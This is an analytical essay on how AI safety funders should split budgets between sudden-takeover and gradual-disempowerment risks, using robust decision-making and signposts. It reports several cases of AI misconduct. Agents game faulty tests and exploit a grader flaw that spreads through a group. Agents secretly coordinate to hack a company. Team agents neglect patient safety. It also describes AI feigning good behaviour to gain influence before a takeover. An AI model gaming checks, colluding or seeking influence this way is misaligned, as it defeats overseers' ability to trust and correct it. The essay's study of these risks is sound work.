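In 2022, the researcher David Manheim challenged the idea that a fast takeoff makes governance useless. He accepted that institutions might have no time to act once takeoff began, but this only makes what they do beforehand more important. Their task depends on how hard it is to make AI safe:

| What it takes to make AI safe | What governance has to do if takeoff is fast |
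|---|---|
| Ordinary training is enough | Very little, because AI systems soon replace or improve human institutions |
| Extra care, using methods people can develop | Make sure beforehand that every early system gets that care, through standards, monitoring and norms |
| A mathematical proof that nobody can yet produce | Prevent people from building such systems, perhaps by monitoring or limiting computing power |

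Manheim suggested three measures that would help however fast takeoff is: monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power, improving security at AI laboratories, and building norms of careful testing. But he conceded that most governance work matters only if takeoff is fairly slow and safety fairly easy, and that some of it could do harm otherwise. His argument therefore answers the objection about speed for only a small part of the governance budget, and a funder who expects a fast takeoff would still have to cut much of the rest.

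A commenter objected that takeoff speed and difficulty are related, because a sudden jump in ability might also break ordinary safety methods. If so, fast takeoffs mostly belong in the bottom row, where the most governance work is needed and has to be done earliest.

A later comparison, *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, also finds that the best strategy depends on the scenario. International cooperation on development works best when timelines are long and safety is easier. Trying to give one side a decisive lead becomes more viable when timelines are shorter, particularly if cooperation looks unlikely. A funder could therefore spend a lot on governance and still not prepare for most of its scenarios.

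### How the plans of 2024 fared

By 2024, the field was no longer ignoring governance, but much of its effort depended on promises from companies. *Have we already lost?*, an April 2026 retrospective on the forum LessWrong, gives its author's understanding of the plan. Companies would promise to pause if tests found dangerous abilities, and researchers would use the extra time to solve the remaining technical and policy problems with help from fairly weak AI systems. The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the near future, so it did not include a ban like the one Sanders and Casar later proposed.

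The second part of *Have we already lost?*, whose author helped propose these promises, concludes that they seem unlikely to hold. Other companies adopted weaker versions than Anthropic's, many of which never mention withdrawing a model, and Anthropic later loosened its own. Elon Musk's xAI may already have broken its policy. The US administration had also turned against AI safety and made international cooperation harder.

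Some things went better. The third part of *Have we already lost?* notes that most government AI safety institutes had survived, and that American voters remained very sceptical of AI, though mainly because of jobs and electricity use.

The US administration's hostility supports anyone who dismissed policy in 2010 because they distrusted governments. But the weakened promises are better evidence against voluntary commitments than against laws, because the companies wrote the promises themselves and could loosen them later, as Anthropic did. A commenter also pointed out that the plan that failed belonged to one group of organisations, and that others had deliberately worked on alternatives.

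### Questions to ask of a present-day budget

A funder can look for the same neglect in its own spending by asking:

- **Which governance projects did we reject, and who estimated their value?** Grace's main complaint was that people dismissed a slowdown before they had thought about it.
- **Do we hold both kinds of work to the same standard?** A funder that pays for research with a 10% chance of success shouldn't reject a law because it might fail.
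- **What do we count as governance?** Forecasting and model testing can fill the budget line without anyone working on a law or an agreement.
- **What would still work if every company broke its promises?** If the answer is nothing, the funder is paying for goodwill.
- **What will be in place before a fast takeoff could begin?** A law that takes six years to pass won't help if AI automates its own research in two.
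- **When did we last test whether officials and voters would listen?** MIRI's assumptions about its audience were out of date by 2023, and perhaps earlier.
- **Would the split change if we changed our minds about takeoff?** If it wouldn't, the cause probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in whom the funder hires or whom it's afraid to offend.

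## Checking whether gradual failures were left out

Laws that require companies to switch off dangerous AI systems are much easier to write than laws that prevent people from gradually losing control when no single system is dangerous. A funder's plan may therefore include governance and still cover only takeovers.

### How people could lose control without a takeover

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 100 companies are each deciding whether to let AI make their hiring and investment decisions. A company that does so gains $1 million a year. Its choice also makes it slightly harder for people to steer the economy, which costs the 100 companies a total of $5 million a year, split evenly. Each company bears only $50,000 of the harm it causes, so it is better off using the AI whatever the others do. If all of them use it, each gains $1 million a year and loses $5 million, even though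 every company made a reasonable choice and no AI system disobeyed anyone.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gave an early account of such a decline and traced it to measurement. People can train AI by trial and error to improve anything they can count quickly, such as profits or reported crimes. They can't do this so easily for what they really want, such as safe streets. An automated police force might reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it. At first people would notice and choose better measures. Eventually choosing them would become too complicated for people, who would hand the job to AI trained in the same way. Meanwhile, many people would be getting richer, and experts would honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong.

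Christiano's second story starts from the same world but ends abruptly. Training rewards good behavior, so it might produce some systems that behave well as a way to gain influence. They would stay useful and harmless as long as people could replace them. Once society depended on them too much to recover from many failing at once, a war or serious cyberattack could set off a cascade of failures that left them in charge.

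*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the two patterns decisive and accumulative. A decisive catastrophe has one cause, such as a superintelligence that takes over every system it can reach. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller harms, which weaken society until it can't survive a shock it could once have absorbed. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, propaganda, surveillance and mass unemployment have already destroyed much of people's trust in one another. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, and governments that can no longer cooperate drift into war. Her main addition is connecting existential risk with harms that people usually treat as matters of ethics or social policy.

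Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, need neither a final shock nor a misaligned system. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence protects people even where they can't vote, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. It could disappear in steps:

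1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most mental work. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't, and fewer people train for jobs that they expect AI to take.
2. Wages shrink as a share of income, so companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want.
3. Governments raise more of their money from AI profits and less from workers. They may then come to resemble states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. They can also replace the soldiers and police who might have refused an order.
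4. AI produces more of the news, entertainment and companionship that shape people's opinions, so people find it harder to agree on what has gone wrong.
5. Each loss makes the others worse. Companies that no longer need many workers, for instance, can use their wealth to lobby against laws that would protect jobs.

In the milder version, people stay comfortable but no longer have much say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people can't meet their basic needs.

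In July 2026 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, published *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* on the blog Windows on Theory. He expects AI to turn out well, but guesses that if it doesn't, the cause will be a "hot mess" of many factors. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI and terrorists use it in an attack. The American government then restricts new models to national security and research inside the laboratories. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first. Much of the damage in this story comes from people's reactions to AI, which the other accounts mostly leave out.

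### Why worst-case planning misses it

Planners who look for the most dangerous scenario usually look for a single event. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's claim that an existential catastrophe must "by its very nature be the decisive moment of human history". Anyone who starts from that definition rules out many gradual failures before estimating how likely they are.

The usual safeguards also depend on specific events. A laboratory can test a model before releasing it, and a monitor can raise an alarm when the model tries to escape. In a gradual failure, every model might pass its tests and no alarm would sound. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. It concludes that much of the work of managing the risk has to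 happen downstream, by influencing how society adopts AI and protecting people's ability to meet their needs.

Suppose a regulator investigates any change that cuts people's share of important decisions by 5% or more. If companies and ministries make 50 changes that each cut it by 2%, people keep 36% of their original share, and the regulator never investigates. A regulator who tracked the total cut would have investigated at the third change.

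A planner could understandably decide that gradual failure is the worst case, since Kulveit and colleagues think it could plausibly lead to extinction. But planning only for gradual failure would repeat the mistake of preparing for one kind of failure, and would leave no effort for dealing with a system that escapes next year.

### What researchers believed in 2020

Researchers who studied these dangers did not, on the whole, consider gradual failure much less likely than a sudden takeover. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report the answers that 75 AI safety and governance researchers gave in August 2020, out of 135 whom they approached. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to estimate the probability that each of these had happened:

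- A single hostile AI quickly became able to dominate the world (they called this "Superintelligence").
- Many AI systems that had learned to seek influence failed catastrophically, as in Christiano's second story.
- AI systems pursued easily measured goals until people permanently lost some influence over the future, as in his first.
- Developments in AI led to a catastrophic war between humans.
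- Somebody deliberately misused AI.
- Something else happened.

The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the first five scenarios and 20% for "something else". The averages were higher, at 15% to 18% for each of the five and 25% for "something else". Going by the average estimates, a funder who prepared only for the first scenario would have covered about a sixth of the risk. Yet Clarke and colleagues noted that this scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, almost all of which had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. By then, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the first scenario since entering the field.

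Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and most respondents gave at least three of the options 10% or less. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, respondents were slightly more worried about scenarios related to their own field. People in policy leaned towards war and misuse, and people in technology towards technical failures. A funder that takes advice from only one of these groups may get a somewhat lopsided list of risks.

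A reader of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* on LessWrong complained that its definition of catastrophe mixed the risks of using too much AI with those of using too little, and the researchers agreed that they should have made this clearer. The survey's third scenario excluded any decline that ended in one of the first two scenarios, so the results don't show how many respondents expected a slow decline with a sudden end.

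Another reader tried to derive priorities from the results, and calculated that work on cooperation would be about half as valuable as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted that anyone could draw such conclusions, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of work can reduce several risks. That seems right. The survey is good evidence that in 2020 the field had thought too little about gradual failure, given what its members believed. It doesn't show how anyone spent their money, and it predates much of the writing on the subject.

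### Cheating and neglect in groups of AI agents

Researchers can't experiment on a whole society, but they have begun to experiment on groups of AI agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

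Catching cheats didn't stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others.

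Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, but a group can also find one by itself. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind run in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. After about an hour they had correctly solved 37. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes the trick had spread through the group, and the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure, much as Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to do.

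A group of AI agents can also do harm when each agent sticks to its own job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases in the test group would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the program couldn't meet both goals and the agents had to decide how many patients to miss.

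With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, teams of one manager agent and eight programmer agents wrote programs that caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs did. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and less likely to fix it when they saw it missing patients. Across all the models, differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

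The size of this effect depends heavily on the task. When the agents built a program to recommend news articles, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap between teams and single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Anthropic's models. But real events support this finding. Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* examines three recent cases, including one in which OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company, and concludes that individually safe agents often don't make a safe group.

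These experiments support two claims in the argument for gradual failure. AI systems may copy a bad practice once somebody rewards it, and they may neglect a result that isn't part of anyone's task. The experiments don't test the central claim, that institutions stop serving people they no longer need. The agents had no customers, courts or voters to answer to, and they worked on short tasks. Most of Vaid's agents also ran on a single model, whereas a society might use many.

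Some of the results are reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When Vaid's networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents also helped, but their timing mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had yet marked as accepted, compared with 82% when the cheat was already marked.

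### Whether people would correct it in time

The obvious objection is that people notice when their lives get worse and do something about it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In their scenarios every feedback loop makes things worse, whereas real societies also have conflict and collective action that can slow a trend or reverse it. Barak likewise thinks a democracy couldn't have a permanent underclass, because voters in widespread economic pain would force the government to act.

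Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider correction and argue that it can move the problem somewhere else. For example, a government might tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues also point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes. That example supports both sides, since many governments did eventually restrict smoking, but only after a great many deaths.

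The disagreement is mostly about timing. People have the most power to correct the decline while the economy still needs their work, but they may not yet see a reason to. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while as AI spreads, then collapse before AI can do every job. Voters who judged by their pay would think things were going well until quite late. Barak has faith in voters, but he notes that governments reacted quickly to Covid and sluggishly to climate change, and he worries that AI may be more like climate change.

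Jedlička still expects major conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive, and thinks it could change society abruptly. His objection is a good reason to think the particular declines others have described are less likely, but a weaker reason to think disaster is less likely.

Another objection is that nobody can test such complicated stories. Kasirzadeh replies that complexity is an advantage because the real world is complex, and that it shows where monitoring is needed. The point about monitoring is reasonable, but a theory that can explain any outcome is no use to a funder, however realistic it is. Kulveit and colleagues do better by proposing things to measure, such as AI's share of national income and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. If AI took over much of the work in an economy and people's share of income and decisions hardly changed,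 that would be evidence against their theory. A fall would be weaker evidence for it, because it could have other causes. The theory of a sudden takeover is hardly easier to test, since a full test might kill everyone.

A worst-case planner might also reply that a gradual decline will probably end in a sudden takeover anyway, so we should prepare for the takeover. Christiano's second story does end that way. A commenter on his post argued that even the quieter version involves robot armies, because by then every effective army would be robotic and people couldn't win if they fought back.

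This is a good argument for work on detecting AI systems that seek influence, which would help whether they act next year or in twenty years, but a poor one for preparing only for the final moment. Christiano thinks people could hardly withstand a cascade of failures unless they had already made a large effort to depend less on fragile machines. Without any battle, generals might one day find that the automated army ignores their orders and that their emergency response doesn't work either.

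Finally, a funder who accepts all this can still reasonably give less weight to gradual failures, but only to the milder ones, since losing some influence while staying rich is better than extinction. The funder should say how much less weight they give these failures.

### Remedies for one kind of failure or both

A funder can sort its existing grants by imagining that every AI system does exactly what its owner wants, and asking which grants would still be useful. In Christiano's account, most of the danger would be gone, because both his stories depend on people failing to build AI that tries to do what they intend. Kulveit and colleagues would expect much of it to remain, since companies and governments could still use obedient AI to replace people. Research on making AI do what its users intend therefore covers both sudden and gradual failures if Christiano is right, but only part of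 the gradual kind if Kulveit and colleagues are.

This is a rough sorting of some other remedies:

| Remedy | Against a sudden takeover | Against gradual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Testing AI agents in groups as well as alone | Helps | Helps a little |
| Keeping essential services able to run without AI | Helps, unless the AI is far superhuman | Helps |
| Better security for power grids and hospitals | Helps a little | Helps, by making a final shock less likely |
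| Power to shut down one dangerous system | Helps | Hardly helps |
| Tracking people's share of income and decisions | Hardly helps | Helps, if somebody acts on it |
| Taxing AI profits to pay for human work | Hardly helps | Helps for a while |
| Reserving the best models for a few users | May help | May make it worse |

The last row is the most awkward because restricting the best models makes it harder for criminals to misuse them or for a dangerous system to spread, but also gives a few officials and companies abilities that nobody else has. Barak fears they could use those abilities to take power. He would rather keep restrictions narrow and give courts, legislatures and the press strong AI of their own so they can keep up with the people they are supposed to check.

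Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on what companies may hand over to AI to work mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. If only one country imposes strict limits, it may also fall behind the others. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for what should follow the stopgaps.

Kasirzadeh proposes that a central body watch the most advanced AI development, where a failure could be sudden, while separate bodies watch for accumulating harm in their own sectors and share what they find. This would suit existing regulators, who already know their industries, but they could easily behave like the agents in the sepsis experiment, each doing its part properly while nobody checked how the parts worked together. One of them would need responsibility for the combined effect and enough authority to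 act even when every sector looked fine by itself.

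## Testing a plan against many futures

A funder that has looked for neglected oversight failures, governance failures and gradual failures will have more things to pay for but no more money, and it still won't know which future it will face. Robust decision-making is a method for this situation. Planners test a plan against many futures, find where it fails and revise it, instead of optimising it for one forecast.

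The method grew out of arguments at RAND about computer simulations of war. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict how the fighting would go. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations provided insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what insight was worth if nobody could trust the model's predictions. Robert Lempert and his colleagues later worked out an answer, which was to run an unreliable model thousands of times with different assumptions and see which plans do tolerably well in most of the runs.

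Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that advice based on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when both experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised. He recommends that experts use several models, keep learning, and work out plans together with decision-makers and the public. This approach suits AI safety because people who will never agree on the speed of takeoff might still agree on which grant to fund.

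### The procedure

1. State the aims, the options and what would count as failure.
2. List the important facts that nobody knows, and generate many futures by varying them together.
3. Work out how every option does in every future.
4. Find what the futures in which the favoured plan fails have in common.
5. Revise the plan or add a new option, and test again.
6. Attach signposts, which are observable events, agreed in advance, that trigger a review or change of plan. Good signposts show that an assumption the plan depends on is starting to fail.

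RAND researchers used an early version to compare four ways of dealing with greenhouse gas emissions: a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, both, or neither. They used a model with 30 uncertain inputs to generate 1,611 futures, all consistent with economic history since 1950 but differing up to tenfold in emissions by the middle of this century. The tax alone did best if climate damage was small and new technology spread easily, but the tax and subsidy together were only slightly worse in those futures and did best in the rest. The researchers then had a computer search the remaining uncertainties for a future that would overturn this conclusion, and it found none.

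Their subsidy also had signposts. It ended once the technology reached a set market share, or if the technology hadn't reached a smaller share after a set number of years.

### The foundation's three options

The foundation can apply the same steps to its table. As before, minimax regret favours the mixed option, B, unless research on the sudden takeover (option A) would give more than a 40% chance of a good outcome if the takeover happened. That chance was 12% in the original table, but suppose it could be anything from 12% to 45%.

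The foundation now knows to investigate how much the research gives. It wouldn't change its decision if it found evidence for 20% instead of 12%, but it would move the whole budget if it found evidence for 45%.

It can also vary the probability of a sudden takeover, with the other two scenarios sharing the rest equally. This table gives the number of percentage points by which B's overall chance of a good outcome falls short of the best option's:

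| Probability of sudden takeover | Research gives 12% | 23% | 34% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| 70% | 0 | 2.4 | 10.1 | 17.8 |
| 90% | 0 | 9.5 | 19.4 | 29.3 |

If the foundation counts a shortfall of more than 10 points as failure, B fails in four of the 20 futures, all in the bottom right corner. B can fail only if the research gives more than 20% and the probability of a sudden takeover is above about 57%, so ruling out either condition would show that B won't fail. A trial of the research might cost much less than settling the argument about takeoff.

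The foundation should also vary numbers other than the research figure to see whether any of them would change its choice. For example, B gives 65% in a gradual failure. If mixed effort is spread too thinly and the true figure is below 63%, the minimax regret choice in the original table becomes C. But with B at 62%, its largest regret is 8 points and C's is 7, so choosing the wrong one would raise the largest regret by only one point. Investigating a number is most valuable when the answer could change the decision and the wrong decision would be much worse.

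The next step is to revise the plan. The foundation could start with B, pay for a small trial of the takeover research, and switch to A if the trial succeeds and the takeover starts to look likely. Suppose a late switch gives results 5 points worse than choosing A from the start. The shortfall in the bottom right cell then drops from 29 points to 5, unless the foundation misses the warning and doesn't switch. To keep the average shortfall in that future below 10 points, the foundation has to catch the warning about four times in five.

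### When robustness calls for more caution

Robust decision-making doesn't always lead to a mixed plan. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, imagined a village beside a clear lake. Development would bring income but also pollution, and beyond some unknown level of pollution the lake would turn cloudy, perhaps permanently. They compared the strategy with the highest expected value, a precautionary strategy, and three versions of robustness:

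- giving up some performance in order to depend less on assumptions;
- doing acceptably across a wide range of futures;
- keeping options open.

All three versions led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that these may be preferable to the optimal strategy when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options. They also thought robustness captured the spirit of the precautionary principle while addressing some of its shortcomings.

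A university course exercise, ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), reworks the problem with two strategies. It reproduces the original only in part, and its author had to estimate the cautious strategy from a graph. The village's best evidence puts the threshold at about 0.8, but it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. A unit of pollution earns the village 1 point, and each year of cloudy water costs it 10. The total results, with later years counting for less, are:

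| True threshold | Strategy that trusts the evidence | Cautious strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 |

Caution lowers the score by about 8 points if the lake is sturdy and raises it by 293 if the lake is fragile. If these are the only two cases, the village should trust the evidence only when it is more than 97% sure the lake is sturdy. *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* also examines the lake and reports that the strategy with the highest expected value deteriorates severely under deep uncertainty.

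The foundation's original table has the opposite pattern, with option A gaining far less in a sudden takeover than it loses in the other scenarios. The same method therefore leads to caution at the lake, where caution is effective and sacrifices little, but away from the worst-case plan at the foundation.

Climate policy looks more like the lake. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) combined published models of economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming into 100 structures. They found the best path of emissions cuts for each structure, then tested every path in all 100 structures.

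The minimax regret path reaches zero emissions by 2050. If every structure is treated as equally likely, the path with the best average result reaches zero nearly 30 years later. Expected peak warming under the minimax regret path averaged 2.2°C and was at most 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 combinations, expected peak warming averaged 2.6°C and reached 5°C.

The path is fast because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused roughly four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and about 15 times as much in the worst cases. The largest regrets mostly came from structures in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth.

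The study is limited because its policies never change as people learn, and because Rennels and colleagues had few models of the cost of cutting emissions to choose from. They therefore explored the danger of doing too little in more depth than the cost of doing too much, which may have biased the result towards caution. The 30-year gap is also hard to interpret. Minimising average regret also led to zero emissions by 2050, even though the option with the lowest average regret always has the best average result when the weights are equal and the units are the same. The gap presumably comes partly from how the study measured regret or which paths it compared.

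Still, the study is good evidence that planning for robustness can lead to more caution than averaging does. A supporter of worst-case planning for AI could use the same argument, but would first have to show that the regrets are lopsided in the same way. In the foundation's table, they would have to show that the research gives more than 40%.

A robust plan can be cautious without being designed only for the worst case. In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) tested climate policies in 2,662 futures, including some in which warming could shut down a major Atlantic current. A planner who maximised the average result cut emissions by about 40% in 2100, while one who considered only the worst 1% of futures cut them by about 80%. Among the more cautious policies, small improvements in the worst futures came with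 large reductions in the average result. The researchers used the worst 1% because the single worst future kept getting worse as they sampled more futures.

They then supposed that people would learn in 2075 whether warming could shut down the current. The worst-case planner hardly changed plans, because the worst futures were those in which carbon dioxide warms the planet most, whatever happens to the current. A planner who considered both the average outcome and the worst futures cut emissions faster after bad news and more slowly after good news, and did noticeably better on average as a result. Signposts are therefore of little use to a planner who would act the same way whatever they showed.

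### The 2026 pilot

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues used a simpler version of the method to ask what governments should be able to do in an AI crisis. Their scenarios covered four types of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each type, they varied the answers to three yes-or-no questions. For loss of control, the questions were whether access to the AI is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself.

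They defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing AI systems that are already in use. They listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, asking five questions about each one in each scenario:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How effective would it be?
- How much harm would using it do?

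They then ranked the capabilities by the share of scenarios in which each one met the conditions of a decision rule. They tried five rules:

| Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | Helps at least partly, and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Helps at least partly, and has no substitute |
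| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

Every rule except the decisive-only rule gave nearly the same ranking, led by institutional mobilisation and joint international action. Under the decisive-only rule, containing deployed AI systems came top, meeting the conditions in 32% of scenarios. Institutional mobilisation met them in only 4%, which suggests that coordination helps in many crises but rarely ends them.

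If most rules do give the same answer, a government can start work before it has settled its attitude to risk. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two first steps that take few resources: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking the government's contacts with laboratories, suppliers and allied regulators.

The agreement among the rules is less significant than it looks, because four of the five require only partial effectiveness, and the worst-case rule is the load-bearing rule applied to only seven scenarios. The one rule that required more effectiveness produced a different order.

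The pilot also exposed a problem with ranking capabilities one at a time. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with most of them might be no better off than one with none. If each of the 12 independently had a 90% chance of working, all of them would work only 28% of the time. A government that prioritized the capabilities that help in the most scenarios could end up with many useful ones but no complete response. All but one of the 13 also generally needed preparation before the crisis.

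Mengesha and colleagues rightly call their ranking tentative. They rated the capabilities themselves, covered only a fifth of their list, and rated no capability more than twice. Their scenarios also lean towards rapid change. In a first check, only about 14% of them fitted "Slow Burn", one of the UK government's five scenarios for 2030. The ratings rank the capabilities but don't show how much to invest or when. The pilot is better evidence that a small team can use the method than that governments should follow its results.

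### Probabilities hidden in the list

Critics can object that robustness analysis still relies on probabilities, which are implicit in the choice of futures. Mengesha and colleagues gave their scenarios no weights, and they concede that the objection applies to their own work.

The foundation's 20 futures have the same problem. B stays within 10 points of the best option in 16 of them, and A, the worst-case plan, in only 13. If the five probabilities in the table are replaced with 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, A stays within 10 points in 19 of the 20 futures and B in 13. The worst-case plan goes from clearly behind to clearly ahead, even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

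The best reply is to publish the conditions under which a plan fails instead of the count. With either set of futures, B fails only if the research gives more than 20% and the takeover's probability is above about 57%. Colleagues can compare those thresholds with their own beliefs, and someone who puts the takeover's probability at 30% can accept B without accepting anyone's list of futures. A funder that still wants a count can repeat it with several sets of weights, one for each camp in the argument, and see whether the answer changes.

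This reply deals with the count but not with what the planners left out. The planners chose which numbers to vary and assumed that the research could give at most 45%. A danger that nobody thought of can't appear among the conditions for failure. British planners could have simulated thousands of influenza pandemics without finding one that contact tracing would slow. Funders can reduce the problem by paying someone who dislikes the plan to add futures in which it fails. They still have to judge whether those futures are likely enough to matter, but they only have to argue about a few thresholds, not the whole future of AI.

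### A budget in three parts

A funder can use the results to divide a budget among work that is useful in most futures, low-cost protection against the worst ones, and a reserve to release when predefined signposts appear.

**Work useful in most futures** might include incident reporting, staff who can evaluate advanced models, and a named lead for each kind of crisis. It should probably get the largest part of the funding, since it depends least on any forecast. One risk is that the funder rates its own favourite grants as useful everywhere, in which case outsiders will rate the same grants much lower. Another is that it funds things that help in every crisis but aren't enough to resolve any of them. In that case, a practice exercise will bring the right people together, but none of them will be able to switch the system off.

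The pilot suggests that the list of extra capabilities needed for the worst futures can be short. Those called for only in the existential scenarios all involved containing computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. A funder might add some research that would matter if ordinary oversight failed. McInerney and colleagues' result suggests stopping when further protection against the worst futures would make the plan do much worse in the others.

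Spending on insurance can grow too large. Each addition looks small compared with extinction, so the funder can drift back into worst-case planning without deciding to. The sign of this is that insurance takes a larger share of the budget every year although the evidence about the danger hasn't changed. Insurance can also be incomplete or out of date, so the funder should be able to list every piece the response needs and who holds it, and should see the whole response work in a drill. The funder is paying for nothing if nobody can produce the plan, as happened with Britain's supposed plan for SARS.

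**A reserve released by signposts.** Each signpost needs a measurement, a threshold, a person who checks it, and an action with money attached. For example:

| Signpost | Action |
|---|---|
| AI completes software projects lasting several weeks, the point at which RAND's review of forecasts suggested revising longer timelines | Pay experienced researchers who can start on fast-takeoff work at once |
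| A small trial of takeover research beats its target | Expand the research |
| The trial misses its target by an agreed date | End it and return the money to the reserve |
| People's share of national income falls by an agreed total since the start | Expand work on gradual failure |

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes how signposts fail. False alarms make them less credible and create pressure to relax the standards, while missed signals let harm build up unnoticed. Without steady funding and skilled staff, measurements also decay into periodic check-ins that give no early warning. Funders can spot this decay by asking when the last reading was taken and what would have happened if it had been worse. Funders should also record false alarms and any harms the signposts missed.

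Reserves are also hard to protect. Mengesha points out that standby capacity benefits many people while its costs fall on a few, so organisations tend to spend too little on it. A board with good applications in front of it will be tempted to spend the reserve now. If the reserve shrinks when no signpost has been crossed, that is a sign the board has given in to the temptation.

The opposite failure is that everyone agrees a signpost has been crossed, but no money is paid out. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and agencies would file in advance what they would do in a given scenario, at what threshold and with what resources. They might also post bonds, which they would lose if they didn't act. A foundation could do something similar by giving its reserve to trustees who must release the money when a threshold is crossed, unless the board publishes its reasons for refusing.

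A fast takeoff is the hardest case for a reserve. AI time horizons have been growing roughly tenfold a year, so a funder that needs a year to approve grants and hire people has to set its threshold at a tenth of the level it fears. If it checks the measurement only once a year, it may need to set the threshold at a hundredth of that level. AI may already have passed a threshold that low, in which case the funder should spend the money on the insurance now. Reserves work better for gradual failures, where people may have years to respond, as long as the funder measures the total change and not just the latest step.

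Some signposts should also lead the planner to move money away from the most dangerous scenario. In McInerney and colleagues' model, the planner who gained the most from new information cut emissions more slowly after learning that the current was safe. If every signpost in a foundation's plan can only increase its work on sudden takeover, the foundation will eventually end up with the worst-case plan, regardless of the evidence.
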